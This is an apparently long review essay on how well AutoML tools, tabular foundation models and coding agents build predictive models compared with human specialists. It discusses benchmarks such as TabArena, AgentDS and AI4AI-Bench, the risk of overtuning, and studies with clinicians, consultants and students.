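The datasets themselves turned out to be a problem. Zöller and Huber had taken many of theirs from the AutoML Benchmark, a collection for comparing AutoML tools, which later grew to 104 datasets. In *TabArena*, Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) checked those 104 against their own criteria, and 15 passed. In all, they reviewed 1,053 datasets from 13 earlier benchmarks and kept 51. They excluded duplicates, tables derived from images, artificial puzzles, datasets with leaks that couldn't be fixed, and datasets whose rows shouldn't be split at random. The clinic's table would have been excluded for the last reason, because it contains repeated patients.

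TabArena uses the remaining 51 datasets and has a public leaderboard that its maintainers update as new models appear. For the first version, they trained about 25 million models, using some 15 years of computing time. They tested most types of model with the default settings and with 200 randomly drawn combinations of settings. Each combination went through eight-fold cross-validation, in which the software divides the training data into eight parts, trains eight models that each leave out a different part, and averages their scores on the parts they left out. This takes eight times as much computing as a single trial but gives a steadier score.

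The leaderboard uses Elo ratings, which come from chess. If one method's rating exceeds another's by d points, its expected chance of doing better on a given dataset is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

A method with a 400-point lead wins about 91% of the time, and one with a 100-point lead wins about 64%. The ratings reflect how often a method wins but not by how much, so a method that is slightly better on every dataset will get a very high rating.

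For years the default choice for tabular data was gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each correcting the errors of those before it. When Erickson and colleagues tuned each type of model and kept only its best version, CatBoost, a gradient-boosted tree program, came first. When they combined the good versions of each type into an ensemble, neural networks came first. An ensemble of all the model types did better still and also beat AutoGluon, an AutoML tool from Amazon that the team included to represent what a practitioner could easily achieve in four hours.

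No human team competes in TabArena. Experts contribute through the search spaces, which the organisers settled with each model's designers where they could. A "tuned baseline" on this leaderboard is therefore an automated search guided by a specialist's knowledge of the model, and it is harder to beat than most working data scientists would be. It may be weaker than the best of them, who would also create new columns from the data. TabArena doesn't allow that, and Erickson and colleagues acknowledge that allowing it could change the ranking.

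Several of the organisers also disclose a stake in the results. Some develop AutoGluon, others designed models on the leaderboard, and Frank Hutter, a co-author of the AutoML textbook, is affiliated with Prior Labs, which sells one of those models.

### Models that need no search

Prior Labs' product is TabPFN, a tabular foundation model. A foundation model is a large network that its developers train once on broad data and others then apply to many tasks. TabPFN makes predictions for each new table without further training, instead of running a search.

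The network's developers train it on artificial tables. For each table, a program invents random causal relationships between columns and generates rows that follow them. The network receives some of the rows with their answers and predicts the answers for the rest. Over a very large number of tables, it learns a general procedure for predicting from examples. The clinic would supply its past appointments with their outcomes, along with the new bookings, and the network would return a probability for each booking without changing its weights. By default, the software repeats this with eight rearranged copies of the table and combines the results.

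Users also have less data to prepare. According to Prior Labs' *Changelog*, they can pass in raw tables without filling gaps, rescaling numbers or converting categories into codes. The developers still search for good settings, but they do it once, when they design the network and the artificial tables.

The first version of TabPFN, in 2023, could handle 1,000 rows, and the second could handle 10,000. Erickson and colleagues found that the second, with tuning and ensembling, beat AutoGluon on the 33 TabArena datasets small enough for it. The current model takes up to a million rows. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the model's most accurate version ranks first of 89 methods on TabArena and wins 96% of comparisons with the best method that isn't a foundation model. The downloadable version leads AutoGluon 1.6, run at its most thorough setting, by 130 Elo points and takes a fifth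 of the time. By the formula above, that lead means it should do better on about 68% of datasets. On this kind of table, a novice who runs one command can now expect a more accurate model than hours of automated search would have produced.

Results from outside the company are more mixed. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*, a 2026 chemistry paper on explosives and similar substances, reports that TabPFN needed a fraction of the time it took to tune and train XGBoost, a widely used program for gradient-boosted trees. *Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) compares the previous version, TabPFN-3, with XGBoost on medical data. TabPFN-3 scored higher on a diabetes dataset (0.842 against 0.828) and a heart disease dataset (0.901 against 0.885), but the differences were smaller than the variation between runs. It scored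 lower on two collections of intensive-care records, MIMIC (0.792 against 0.819) and eICU (0.759 against 0.792), and those differences were larger than the variation between runs.

TabArena includes only tables for which a random split is appropriate. A newer benchmark, BeyondArena, adds harder cases, such as predicting for a later period or for a hospital absent from the training data. Earlier foundation models fell behind conventional ones there. Prior Labs responded by generating more artificial tables in which the test rows come from a different group, and TabPFN-3.5 now ranks first on BeyondArena overall. Tuned ensembles of conventional neural networks still do best on grouped data, time-ordered data and large tables. Prior Labs says its model matches them on grouped and time-ordered tables of up to 100,000 rows.

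The clinic has this harder kind of problem because it wants predictions for new patients. Anyone may download TabPFN's weights for research or evaluation, but using the model or its outputs commercially or in production requires a separate licence.

### Coding agents against conventional search

Training a language model is a different kind of problem, because there is no table and each trial occupies an expensive processor. Ferreira and colleagues used Karpathy's autoresearch, with its five-minute trials, to compare nine methods. Four were conventional (TPE, CMA-ES, random search and SMAC, a form of Bayesian optimisation), four relied on a language model, and one was a hybrid. Of the eight non-hybrid methods, seven chose values for the same 14 hyperparameters, and one, modelled on Karpathy's agent, could rewrite the training code. Each method had 24 hours of training time on one graphics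 processor, and the researchers repeated every run with three random seeds, the numbers that fix a program's chance decisions.

The main experiments used the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, a free Chinese model. Further runs used stronger models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The scores below are in bits per byte, so lower is better. The last column gives the standard deviation across the three seeds.

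| Method | Mean best score | Spread |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's starting settings | 0.991 | |
| Agent choosing the 14 settings (Qwen) | 0.9904 | 0.0002 |
| Random search | 0.9873 | 0.0021 |
| Agent editing code (Qwen) | 0.9814 | 0.0046 |
| CMA-ES | 0.9785 | 0.0036 |
| SMAC | 0.9778 | 0.0020 |
| Agent editing code (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9770 | 0.0027 |
| TPE | 0.9768 | 0.0019 |
| Centaur, the hybrid (Qwen) | 0.9763 | 0.0005 |
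| Centaur, the hybrid (Claude Opus 4.6) | 0.9739 | 0.0012 |

The agent that could only choose settings barely improved on the starting point and did worse than random search. It kept proposing small variations on what it had already tried. Agents that could edit the code did much better. The gap between Claude and TPE, a conventional method, is 0.0002, about a tenth of the spread between seeds, so the experiment does not show which is better. For Claude, the figures therefore do not support the paper's conclusion that agents that edit code still fall short of the best conventional methods.

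Centaur combines CMA-ES with a language model. CMA-ES proposes every trial, but on about 30% of them the language model receives the proposal, along with the centre, width and covariance matrix of the distribution behind it. The language model can replace the proposal, and CMA-ES learns from the result either way. In one trial, CMA-ES proposed a batch size of 61 and a pattern in which every attention layer covers the whole text. The language model, Qwen, changed the batch size to 64, which suits the hardware, and chose a pattern that needs less memory. The trial set a new best score for that run. CMA-ES receives only numbers, so it had no advance information about which batch size suits the hardware or which pattern needs less memory.

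With Claude, Centaur beat TPE by 0.0029, a little over twice the uncertainty from using three seeds, so the result is suggestive but not conclusive. Giving the language model more control made the results worse. When Qwen decided 80% of the trials, the score was 0.9902, close to where the search had started.

Ferreira and colleagues did not count the time that the language models spent thinking, which favoured the agents. But the agents, unlike Karpathy's, could not search the web or read documentation, which put them at a disadvantage. The result comes from a single task, and Anthropic has since replaced Claude Opus 4.6 with stronger models, so the tie between TPE and the older Claude is weak evidence that conventional search would match a current one.

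### Whether agents redesign models or tune them

Li (2026) argues in *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* that agents do more than adjust numbers. Two agents, running on Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, designed 10,469 experiments over 27 days on recognising collisions in dashcam videos. For each experiment, the agents picked a pretrained network to process the images, a second network to follow events over time, and the training settings. Li found that the choice of the two networks accounted for 94% of the variation in scores.

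The 94% share depends heavily on how often the agents tried each combination. When Li took ten experiments from each, it fell to 50%. The figure shows that the choice of network matters for this task, not that the agents chose well, since it would be high even if they had chosen at random. In Li's check on a second dataset, 31 configurations drawn at random without an agent gave a share of 75%.

A comparison with random search is more relevant to what the agents contributed. After 50 experiments, the agents' best score was 0.985, while random search had reached 0.965. But Li started counting the agents' experiments late in the project, when they already had weeks of results to learn from, while random search started with none. The agents also chose mostly from a list of networks that Li had specified, although combining three image networks was their own idea.

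The project's bugs may be more informative than its statistics. For most of the 27 days, the evaluation code loaded the wrong data split, so 8,730 experiments were scored on a contaminated test set. Two other bugs made the software silently ignore the loss function and one of the network options that the agents had selected. The agents kept proposing experiments until people found the faults. When an experiment crashed, a language model diagnosed the error and repaired the code at the first attempt in 52 of 64 cases. The agents in this project could handle failures that produced an error message, which leakage does not. They wrote configurations and did not inspect the evaluation code, so this was not a fair test of whether they could have found the leak if told to look.

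Newer models have had more freedom. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) asked agents to improve the published training method in each of ten research projects. An agent had four hours to edit and test the code. The researchers then ran the result from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored it with an evaluation that the agent could not access. The agents included Claude Opus 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6.

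Chi and colleagues had a language model classify 263 of the submissions by what they changed. Of these, 141 changed only how the training ran, such as its length, its learning rate or which saved copy to keep. The other 122 changed how the model learns, by altering the loss, the update rule, the data or the source of the correct answers. The share of submissions in this second group rose from 8% when agents used the lowest reasoning setting to 64% when they used the highest.

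Some of these changes went well beyond tuning. One project used trial and error to train a model to solve puzzles. Several agents instead generated puzzles, worked out the best move at every step and trained the model to copy them, which gave a perfect or nearly perfect score. Another project shrank a language model by deleting some of its weights. The original method produced a model with a perplexity (a measure of how poorly a model predicts text) of 53.4. One agent retrained the model after the deletion and lowered its perplexity to about 13.

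The agents also failed often, doing worse than the researchers' original method or producing nothing usable in 124 of 290 attempts. The average score was 0.166 on a scale where 0.1 is the original method and 1 is the best conceivable result. This low average is hard to interpret because the top of the scale is out of reach on several tasks. A perplexity of 1, for instance, would mean predicting every word of a text with certainty. The count of successes and failures is clearer, and it suggests that an agent's changes to an expert's method are still worth checking before anybody adopts them.

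### Agents against teams of data scientists

To compare automated systems directly with people, researchers have again turned to contests. MLE-bench is a collection of past Kaggle competitions in which agents write and run all the code themselves, and some systems for such contests have since reached the level of Grandmaster, Kaggle's highest rank. Chi and colleagues point out that the dataset in these contests is fixed, so entrants win by building good features and combining models, while the learning algorithm comes from a standard library. The contests are therefore a poor test of research ability, but they match the everyday work of many data scientists fairly closely.

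Luo, Du and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDS Technical Report*, wanted a contest that an agent could not win with routine methods, so they created 17 challenges in six industries, including healthcare, insurance and retail banking. In October 2025, 80 people in 29 teams competed for ten days. The researchers later ran three agent tools, all using Claude Opus 4.7, on the same challenges. MorphMind would have finished 9th, Claude Code 10th and Julius AI 11th. GPT-5.5 would also have finished 11th, after writing one program per challenge without seeing any results.

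Luo and colleagues conclude that human expertise "remains essential" and give examples from the teams of what it contributed. In the healthcare challenges, participants compared patients' vital signs with medically normal ranges and built features from the differences. Several teams started with fully autonomous agents but switched to directing them step by step.

The design favoured the teams in three ways, however. Each agent had ten minutes per challenge, or less than three hours for all 17, while teams of up to four people had ten days and could submit 100 attempts at each. The teams could also use any AI tools they liked, including agents, so the ranking compares unsupervised agents with people who had AI help rather than people working without AI. Finally, the organisers built the data to defeat generic methods. They moved information that affected the answer from the main table into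 photographs, documents or other files, then checked that XGBoost did badly on the table alone. Real companies do have information scattered across files, but the contest can't show how often the information missing from the table is decisive.

The scoring, on the other hand, flattered the agents. If n teams submit an entry for a challenge, the one in place r gets

q = (n + 1 − r) / n,

and a team that skips the challenge gets zero. The overall score averages these results. Many teams attempted only a few challenges, which is why the median team scored just 0.156. An agent that attempts everything and does moderately well each time will pass all of them. MorphMind's overall score of 0.510 means that it typically landed in the middle of those who had submitted an entry. The best team scored 0.860.

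The agents' middling result is quite strong, given that they had ten minutes and their human competitors had AI tools and days to work. H2O also produced a middling entry in 2019 after an hour of computing, but the agents also had to read documents and write their own programs. How they would have done with ten days, or with a newer model, is unknown.

### Overtuning

Some AgentDS participants chose a model with a slightly lower validation score because they suspected that the top score was due to luck. Automated tools rarely take this precaution. It guards against what *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) calls "overtuning", in which a search optimizes a noisy validation score so aggressively that it ends up with settings that do worse on new data.

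An optimistic validation score alone is a milder fault than overtuning, in which the search finds a better model but discards it. H2O's log loss on Otto was 0.455 in validation and 0.496 on the contest's test data, so a user would have expected too much from the model, but it may still have been the best one the search found.

Suppose the clinic has a validation set of 200 appointments. Early in the search, the tool finds a candidate that gets 34 of them (17%) wrong and would get 18% of future appointments wrong. Later it tries 50 candidates that would each get 21% of future appointments wrong. Each has about a 7% chance of getting 33 or fewer validation cases wrong by luck. If their results were independent, the chance that at least one of them replaced the better candidate would be 1 − 0.93⁵⁰, or about 97%. The validation score would improve while the error in use rose from 18% to 21%.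 In practice, models tend to fail on the same cases, so the risk is lower, but it still grows with every trial.

Unlike leakage, overtuning can happen with clean data. A larger validation set or cross-validation reduces it, but cross-validation takes more computing. Small organisations with little data are most at risk, and they are among those AutoML was meant to help. A novice can't detect the problem from the tool's own score, which only improves as the search goes on.

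Overfitting to validation data can also distort benchmark results. Ferreira and colleagues rank their methods by the best validation score among some 300 or more trials. In Li's project, where agents compared thousands of scores, model rankings on validation data agreed only moderately with those on test data (a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect agreement). TabArena avoids the problem by scoring the chosen models on separate test data, several times for each dataset.

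### What happens outside the contest

Even a flawless benchmark tests only a small part of a data scientist's job. Zöller and Huber cite a 2016 estimate that data scientists spend 60–80% of their time cleaning data and building features, and 4% on tuning. The exact shares have surely changed, but a tool could still get the best score on every benchmark with prepared data and leave most of the work to people. A high score also doesn't show that a model answers a useful question.

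Specialists also ran the tools in all of these tests, and sometimes had to intervene to keep them running. ATM, one of the six tools Zöller and Huber tested, deleted every row with a missing value, which left five datasets empty and crashed the program. Another tool stopped if its first trial failed, so the researchers restarted it up to 100 times. H2O, which won both Kaggle comparisons, crashed on four datasets, and they could not find out why. They left the failures out of their averages, but a physician or shop owner whose only tool failed on their only dataset would have had no model.

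## Experiments with people: novices, clinicians and data scientists

Since 2019, several teams have tested whether an AutoML tool can make up for a lack of training by giving it to people with different amounts of training and seeing what they build. These experiments mostly involved small groups, small datasets and a few hours of work.

### How much skill matters without a tool

AutoML has little expertise to replace if beginners tune models as well as experts do. In *Black Magic in Deep Learning*, Anand, Wang and colleagues (2020) tested whether experience improves tuning by having 31 people each tune the same image classifier by hand. Eight had never worked with deep learning, 12 had less than nine months of experience and 11 had more. They all used the same type of processor and had up to two hours. The researchers withheld the names of the dataset and the network so that nobody could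 recall settings that had worked on them before.

The classifier had 15 hyperparameters. Participants had to set four of them, such as the batch size and the number of epochs, and could leave the other 11 at common default values. They could watch each run and cancel it if it looked bad. After a participant chose final settings, the researchers trained the network with them ten times and measured its accuracy on 500 new images.

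Experienced participants generally did better and needed fewer attempts. The rank correlation between months of experience and final accuracy was 0.60, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that accuracy always rises with experience. A correlation this strong would appear by chance less than once in a thousand such experiments. Anand and colleagues also report that the three groups differed significantly, but they used Levene's test, which compares the spread of results rather than their averages, so only the correlation is evidence that experience goes with accuracy.

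Novices seem to have gone wrong by abandoning the default settings, which have expertise built into them. Most participants with some experience left all 11 optional settings at their defaults at first and built from there. Novices started changing them immediately and said they had guessed most of their choices. Everyone who began with the defaults ended above 50% accuracy, while the average for all participants was 55.9%, with a very wide spread. Software that starts from sensible defaults and searches outwards would spare novices this mistake, although the defaults don't fully explain the good results, since mainly experienced people used them.

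The experiment shows that tuning takes skill, but not that software can supply that skill, because no group used an automated search. The researchers trained the network with 320 random combinations of settings, which averaged 41.8%. That is the expected result of a single random trial, whereas a random search keeps the best of many. Participants tried about 15 combinations each. By the formula for random search, 15 random trials have a 54% chance of including one of the best 5% of combinations, so a very simple tool might have competed seriously with the participants.

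Some of the apparent benefit of experience could also come from other differences between the groups, such as a better grounding in mathematics or programming. The team recruited novices through posters and email lists in various fields, and experienced participants through a deep-learning course for master's students and researchers. Everyone worked on the same network and dataset, so the correlation could be weaker or stronger with other networks or data.

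### Data scientists with and without AutoML

In *AutoDS*, Wang, Andres and colleagues (2021) compared professional data scientists who had an automated tool with others who didn't. They recruited 30 at a multinational technology company and randomly assigned half to AutoDS, a prototype that prepares the data, picks an algorithm, tunes it and ranks up to eight finished models. The other half wrote Python in a notebook, with the data already loaded and five algorithms suggested. Everyone had 30 minutes to predict heart disease from the records of 303 patients.

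The tool's users averaged an AUC of 0.919, a modest gain over the notebook users' 0.899. One notebook user scored 0.923, above the tool users' average, in under 18 minutes.

The groups differed more in their mistakes. All 15 people with AutoDS submitted a valid result, but seven of the 15 notebook users did not. Some scored their model on the data they had trained it on, and others reported a metric other than the required AUC. AutoDS prevents both mistakes because it automatically splits the data and displays the AUC. Failing to split the data is more serious than reporting the wrong metric, which does not make the model worse, because without a test set the builder cannot tell how good the model is. Wang and colleagues attribute only two of the seven failures to a missing split, so the total of seven overstates how often these professionals did unsound work.

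Those seven people are also missing from the AUC comparison, because their scores weren't comparable. The experiment therefore compares all of the tool's users with the eight most careful notebook users. If careful people also build better models, the tool's real advantage was larger than 0.02. But chance could have raised the scores of the tool's users more, because they chose from eight models and notebook users chose from about three. With so few patients, the best of eight scores will tend to owe more to luck than the best of three.

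When asked how confident they would be in their model, the tool's users averaged 2.4 out of 5, while the notebook users, including those whose reported scores were wrong, averaged 3.3. Confidence seems to have come from writing the code, whether or not the code was right. Still, the participants' trust in such systems rose from 2.7 to 3.5 after they used the tool, and all 15 said they wanted it for their daily work. Practitioners express a similar mix of trust and doubt in interviews.

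AutoDS took about four minutes to set up and run, and its users spent much of the remaining time trying to understand what it had done. Seven of them edited the code it generated: two improved their model, two made it slightly worse, and three gave up and kept the original. Seven people chose a model that did not have the top score, in some cases because they had already put work into the one they chose. The AgentDS contestants who passed over the top-scoring model did so because they suspected its score was due to luck.

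### Clinicians and students against specialists

The claim about access depends more on how a beginner with a tool compares with a specialist without one. Medical researchers have run most of these comparisons, and the closest match comes from an eye clinic in Montreal. Touma, Hammou and colleagues (2024), in *Comparing code-free deep learning models to expert-designed models for detecting retinal diseases*, had an ophthalmology resident who could not code and a postdoctoral researcher in AI each build models from the same 1,173 retinal scans. The models had to sort the scans, supplied as short videos and as single images, into healthy eyes and four diseases.

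The resident uploaded the scans to Google's Cloud AutoML and let it train for 17 node-hours, the platform's unit of computing time. The postdoc adapted ten existing video networks and several image networks by hand. After 30 days, the team showed the postdoc the resident's results and let the postdoc try any other technique to match or beat them.

The resident's model classified 94.1% of the videos correctly and the postdoc's best model 96.7%, a difference of about three of the 118 test videos. The resident's model led by 0.984 to 0.910 on the area under the precision-recall curve, which rewards a model for catching cases without raising false alarms. The two did equally well on single images. The postdoc had more time, a target to beat and the chance to enter the best of ten networks, while the resident made one attempt. The resident, a beginner, still did about as well, which is good evidence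 that the platform supplied most of the modelling skill this task required.

Padmanabhan, Yuan and colleagues (2019), in *Physician-Friendly Machine Learning*, make a bolder claim on weaker evidence. They compared auto-sklearn with a graduate student who had earned an A in a machine-learning course. Auto-sklearn ran for 30 minutes on each of two heart-disease datasets. The paper reports that the student took 432 hours on one and 360 on the other, but these figures are 18 and 15 calendar days multiplied by 24, so they include nights. The student also spent some of those days learning the software library, and had a good model on the first day for the smaller dataset and on the seventh for the larger one. The tool still saved days of work, but far fewer hours than the paper suggests.

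The models were almost equally accurate. On the smaller dataset, auto-sklearn scored 85% and the student 84%, a difference of one patient in a test set of 100. On the larger one, both scored 74%. The paper emphasizes AUC, where auto-sklearn led by 0.93 to 0.82 and by 0.80 to 0.73. That lead may be a measurement error, because the student's AUCs are suspiciously close to the student's accuracies. AUC should be computed from a model's graded risk scores. If it is computed from yes-or-no answers instead, it drops to roughly the model's accuracy when both outcomes are about equally common, as they were here. The AutoDS experiment also used the smaller dataset, and its eight successful notebook users averaged 0.899 within half an hour.

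No physician built a model in Padmanabhan and colleagues' experiment, despite the paper's title. They argue that a physician could have, because auto-sklearn needs only four lines of code. But someone first has to install the library and load a correctly formatted table.

*A Neophyte With AutoML* (Bezrukavnikov and Linder, 2021) reports a beginner's results with three free AutoML tools. Bezrukavnikov, who was based at a Moscow school and had little experience of machine learning, used competition data to predict bank customers' age groups from three years of spending. When trained on 1,000 customers, Amazon's AutoGluon was right 59.7% of the time, against 58.6% for a CatBoost model with settings chosen by professional data scientists. With 250 or 500 customers, CatBoost beat all three tools and trained much faster.

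Bezrukavnikov kept the data this small because the tools were too slow on an ordinary computer. The full table had 30,000 rows, and the slowest tool took more than two hours on 1,000. In the competition, Bezrukavnikov's best result had been 64.4%. For someone without a powerful machine, the time the search takes may be better spent training one reasonable model on more data.

### What one builder and one hospital cannot show

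With one person on each side, nobody can separate the tool's effect from the person's. Among the experts in Anand and colleagues' experiment, accuracy differed by up to five percentage points on the same task. The resident and the postdoc in Montreal were only 2.6 points apart on the videos, so a different postdoc might have lost or won clearly. A different resident would perhaps have mattered less, because the platform made most of the decisions, but a single run cannot confirm that.

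The scans in Montreal also came from one hospital and one type of machine, as did the test set. *Comparing code-free and bespoke deep learning approaches in ophthalmology* (Wong, O’Byrne and colleagues, 2024) reviewed tests of code-free models on data from elsewhere. A model that screened for diabetic eye disease kept its accuracy of 97%, while the accuracy of one that guessed a person's sex from a photograph of the retina fell from 86.5% to 78.6%. Another model recognised the stages of cataract surgery in videos, and its precision, the share of its positive answers that were correct, fell from 81% to 54.2%. A beginner who looked only at accuracy would have missed this decline, because accuracy fell only from 96% to 93%. With many possible stages, a model can score well on accuracy by correctly ruling out the stages a clip does not show.

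The review by Wong and colleagues cannot show whether code-free or specialist-built models lose more performance when they are used at a different hospital. It matched five code-free studies with five in which specialists had built a model for a similar purpose. Four of the code-free studies reported a test on outside data, but none of the specialist studies did. The paired studies also used different datasets.

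One of the specialist models in the review predicts missed appointments, as the imaginary clinic wants to do, and was trained on records from children's eye departments in Oregon. Its AUC was 0.90 for returning patients and 0.64 for new ones, and it identified only 14% of the new patients who failed to come. Past attendance was one of its most useful inputs, and new patients have none. The clinic would gain little by switching between specialists and a tool, because the data limit how well either can predict.

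### Consultants with GPT-4

Language models can also help with the steps before and after tuning, since most of that work involves writing code or interpreting results. The largest trial of this with non-specialists was in spring 2024 at Boston Consulting Group, a management consultancy. In *GenAI as an Exoskeleton*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues randomly assigned consultants either to receive GPT-4 and short training in using it for technical problems, or to learn to use Google and the sites where programmers look for answers. Of the 986 people who signed up, 487 completed the experiment, and dropout was similar in both groups.

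Each consultant received two of three 90-minute tasks. In the coding task, they cleaned and merged two datasets in Python. In the statistics task, they looked for mistakes in a flawed analysis plan and interpreted plots of a model's errors. In the prediction task, they modeled the results of international football matches. The designers made sure that GPT-4 would answer each task incorrectly on its own. For comparison, 44 of the company's data scientists did the same tasks without AI. The table shows how many percentage points the consultants' average scores were below the data scientists'.

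| Task | Without GPT-4 | With GPT-4 | With GPT-4, comfortable with coding beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | 63 | 14 | 5 |
| Statistics | 32 | 12 | 5 |
| Prediction | 43 | 26 | 20 |

GPT-4 raised scores by about 49, 20 and 18 points. The coding gain is striking because more than 60% of the consultants had never coded or knew only the basics, and older tools mostly left data cleaning to people. The remaining 14-point gap could have been due to chance. The consultants stayed well behind on prediction, even those who could already code.

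The prediction task had no correct answer to compare with, so Wiles and colleagues measured how far each consultant's results were from the nearest answer by a data scientist. A good model of a kind that none of the 44 data scientists had thought of would have scored badly. The gap shows that consultants with GPT-4 worked differently from data scientists, which is probably a disadvantage here but does not necessarily mean that they predicted football worse.

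Afterwards, the consultants answered five technical questions without GPT-4, and the two groups did equally well. The paper concludes that GPT-4's users retained little or no knowledge. The comparison shows only that they learned no more than the people who used ordinary websites. Neither group had much chance to learn in about three hours of timed work.

The GPT-4 group also became worse at judging the tool. The researchers showed everyone seven problems and asked how likely GPT-4 was to solve each. For the four it couldn't solve, people who had just used it gave estimates 5 to 10 points higher than the others did. The consultants who overrated GPT-4 at the start still gained a lot from it, so overconfidence did little harm on these tasks, though it could do more where nobody checks the answers.

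Wiles was a paid consultant to the company at the time of the trial, and one co-author worked for OpenAI, which helped to design the tasks. The trial's age is a more important limitation. The consultants used GPT-4, a chatbot that could not be trusted to do any of these tasks alone, so their results are weak evidence of what the same people could do with an agent that runs its own code and corrects its errors.

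### Later language models

A year later, Ma and Ji (2025), in *Evaluating large language models in biomedical data science challenges*, tested OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 with 33 graduate students at Duke University. The students entered six past Kaggle contests on health and biology, with tasks such as predicting who smokes or which mushrooms are poisonous. They could not write any code themselves and had to describe what they wanted in ordinary English. The resulting programs worked in 95% of cases, and most entries ranked between the 25th and 75th percentiles of human competitors.

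Some of the students' expertise was unnecessary, since telling the model which algorithm or software package to use made no significant difference. The only strategy that clearly helped was telling the model its result wasn't good enough and asking for a better one. Ma and Ji repeated this with three other language models, and the second attempt beat the first in nearly 90% of cases. A program could send that request as easily as a student, and Karpathy's autoresearch does roughly that.

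The students were taking a data-science course, so they weren't complete beginners, and no group did the contests without AI. The contests supplied clean tables and offered no prize money. When the researchers gave o3 six harder contest problems, such as finding blood vessels in three-dimensional scans, it beat only about 20% of the entrants. The harder contests offered prizes and probably attracted stronger competitors, which accounts for some of the drop.

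In *Benchmarking large language models for predictive modeling in biomedical research*, Sarwal, Tarca and colleagues (2026) removed the user almost entirely. They gave eight language models one prompt per task, ran whatever code came back, and compared the results with those of research teams that had spent up to three months on the same problems. Four of the eight models produced no working program for any task. The best results from the others roughly equalled the median team's on three tasks and beat the winning team's on the fourth, estimating the age of a placenta from chemical marks on its DNA. The typical error on that task was 1.12 weeks, against 1.24 for the winning team.

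None of these model-building trials used a language model released in 2026, and current agents can do far more without supervision. Evidence from ordinary programming also becomes outdated quickly. *Training for sustainable scientific software in the AI era* (2026) cites three field experiments with 4,867 professional developers, in which an AI assistant increased completed tasks by about 26%, with larger gains for the less experienced. It also cites a trial in which early-2025 tools made experienced developers 19% slower on projects they knew well. These results fit the idea that AI helps people most where they are least skilled, but none of the studies involved building predictive models.

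### Skills the tools replaced and skills they did not

In these experiments, software chose the algorithm, tuned it and did much of the routine coding, and people with little training got results close to those of specialists on prepared data. People still had to decide what the data meant, how to test the model and which mistakes to tolerate. In most of the studies, an expert had made those decisions before the beginner started.

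In Montreal, an experienced retinal surgeon labelled all 1,173 scans with the help of the patients' charts. The team collected up to one scan from each eye and randomly split the scans into training and test sets in advance, so scans of a patient's two eyes could have ended up in different sets. Both builders used the same split, which keeps the comparison fair, but both scores may be somewhat too high.

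Shenoy, Samra and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician-Led Code-Free Deep Learning for Detecting Papilledema and Pseudopapilledema*, avoided this kind of leakage because they knew to look for it. Their clinical team in Leicester, which had little coding experience, wanted to recognise a swelling of the optic nerve that can be a sign of a brain tumour. They had 813 images from 289 patients, so they kept all of a patient's images on the same side of the data split. They chose three commercial platforms partly because these let users set the split themselves. They also needed a custom script to evaluate the models, since the platforms returned only a confidence score for each diagnosis.

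The choice of platform affected the result. The AUC for detecting the swelling was 0.90 with Amazon's service, 0.88 with Google's and 0.82 with Medic Mind's. The Amazon and Google models each misclassified two of the 65 test images with swelling as normal, and the Medic Mind model misclassified six. Shenoy and colleagues did not have a specialist build a model for comparison or test their own models at another hospital. But they show that a beginner who buys one product and trusts its settings could end up with a noticeably worse model than a beginner who compares several.

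Which mistakes to tolerate matters most in a study from Israel. In *Comparing manual vs. automated machine learning and deep learning models*, Shuchami, Glebov and colleagues (2026) predicted which elderly patients would die within a year of surgery for a broken hip. Their own best model was a hand-tuned XGBoost. For the automated version, they asked o3 to write a program around TPOT, a free AutoML tool, and ran it unchanged. The AUCs were practically equal, at 0.846 and 0.844, but the models would classify patients very differently. The table applies the models' published error rates to 1,000 patients, of whom 369 would die, the same proportion as in the hospital's records.

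| | Hand-tuned model | Automated model |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths predicted | 216 | 327 |
| Deaths missed | 153 | 42 |
| Survivors wrongly flagged | 61 | 230 |

The automated model would find 111 more of the patients who die, but it would also raise 169 more false alarms. AUC doesn't reflect this difference because it ignores the cut-off above which the hospital treats a patient as high-risk. Staff could move the cut-off of either model, and with such similar AUCs they could probably make the two behave much alike. But they would have to know that the cut-off exists and decide how many needless follow-ups to accept for each additional death foreseen. Shuchami and colleagues present the automated route as suitable for clinicians without technical expertise, but they wrote the prompt themselves and designed it to copy the method they had just used by hand.

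People also had to work out what other information might help. In Sarwal and colleagues' experiment, the best language model scored an AUC of 0.59 at predicting very early births from vaginal bacteria, while the best human team in a contest reached 0.92. The contest teams could use further data about the women and samples from several points in time, which the language models' prompts did not include. Better tuning would probably not have closed that gap. But more information does not guarantee a better prediction. The winning team on the placenta task used extra clinical details and still lost to a simple model without them.

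Coding agents may eventually take on some of these decisions, but so far they seem to leave beginners less able to check the result. *(Im)Paired Programming*, a 2026 experiment, compared people who used coding agents with people who used chatbots. It reports that novices with agents handed in code as accurate as that of experts but understood it less well. The agents helped with the original task, but their users did no better when they later had to extend the program, though they still preferred the agents.

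## Interviews and surveys: how practitioners use the tools

Unlike participants in experiments, people who use AutoML at work pick their own problems, have to defend the results to clients or regulators, and can stop using the tool if it hinders them. Several research teams have asked them how and why they use it. Most of these studies appeared between 2021 and 2023, before coding agents could build models on their own. Nearly everyone in the studies already knew some machine learning.

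### What users say they gain

Between October 2019 and March 2020, Xin, Wu and colleagues interviewed 16 people who had used AutoML for real work such as credit scoring, fraud detection and brain scan analysis (*Whither AutoML?*, 2021). On a five-point scale, the users gave the tools 4.1 for saving time and 3.88 for producing better models. The gains in accuracy were usually small, and users did not consider them enough reason to adopt a tool.

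The tools could save a lot of time. A data scientist at a travel company examined 50 models while colleagues working by hand got through two or three. Others used a quick run to find out whether a problem was worth pursuing, or to check their data, since a strange result often meant something was wrong with the table. A biomedical researcher valued the software because it had found good models of types she would never have tried.

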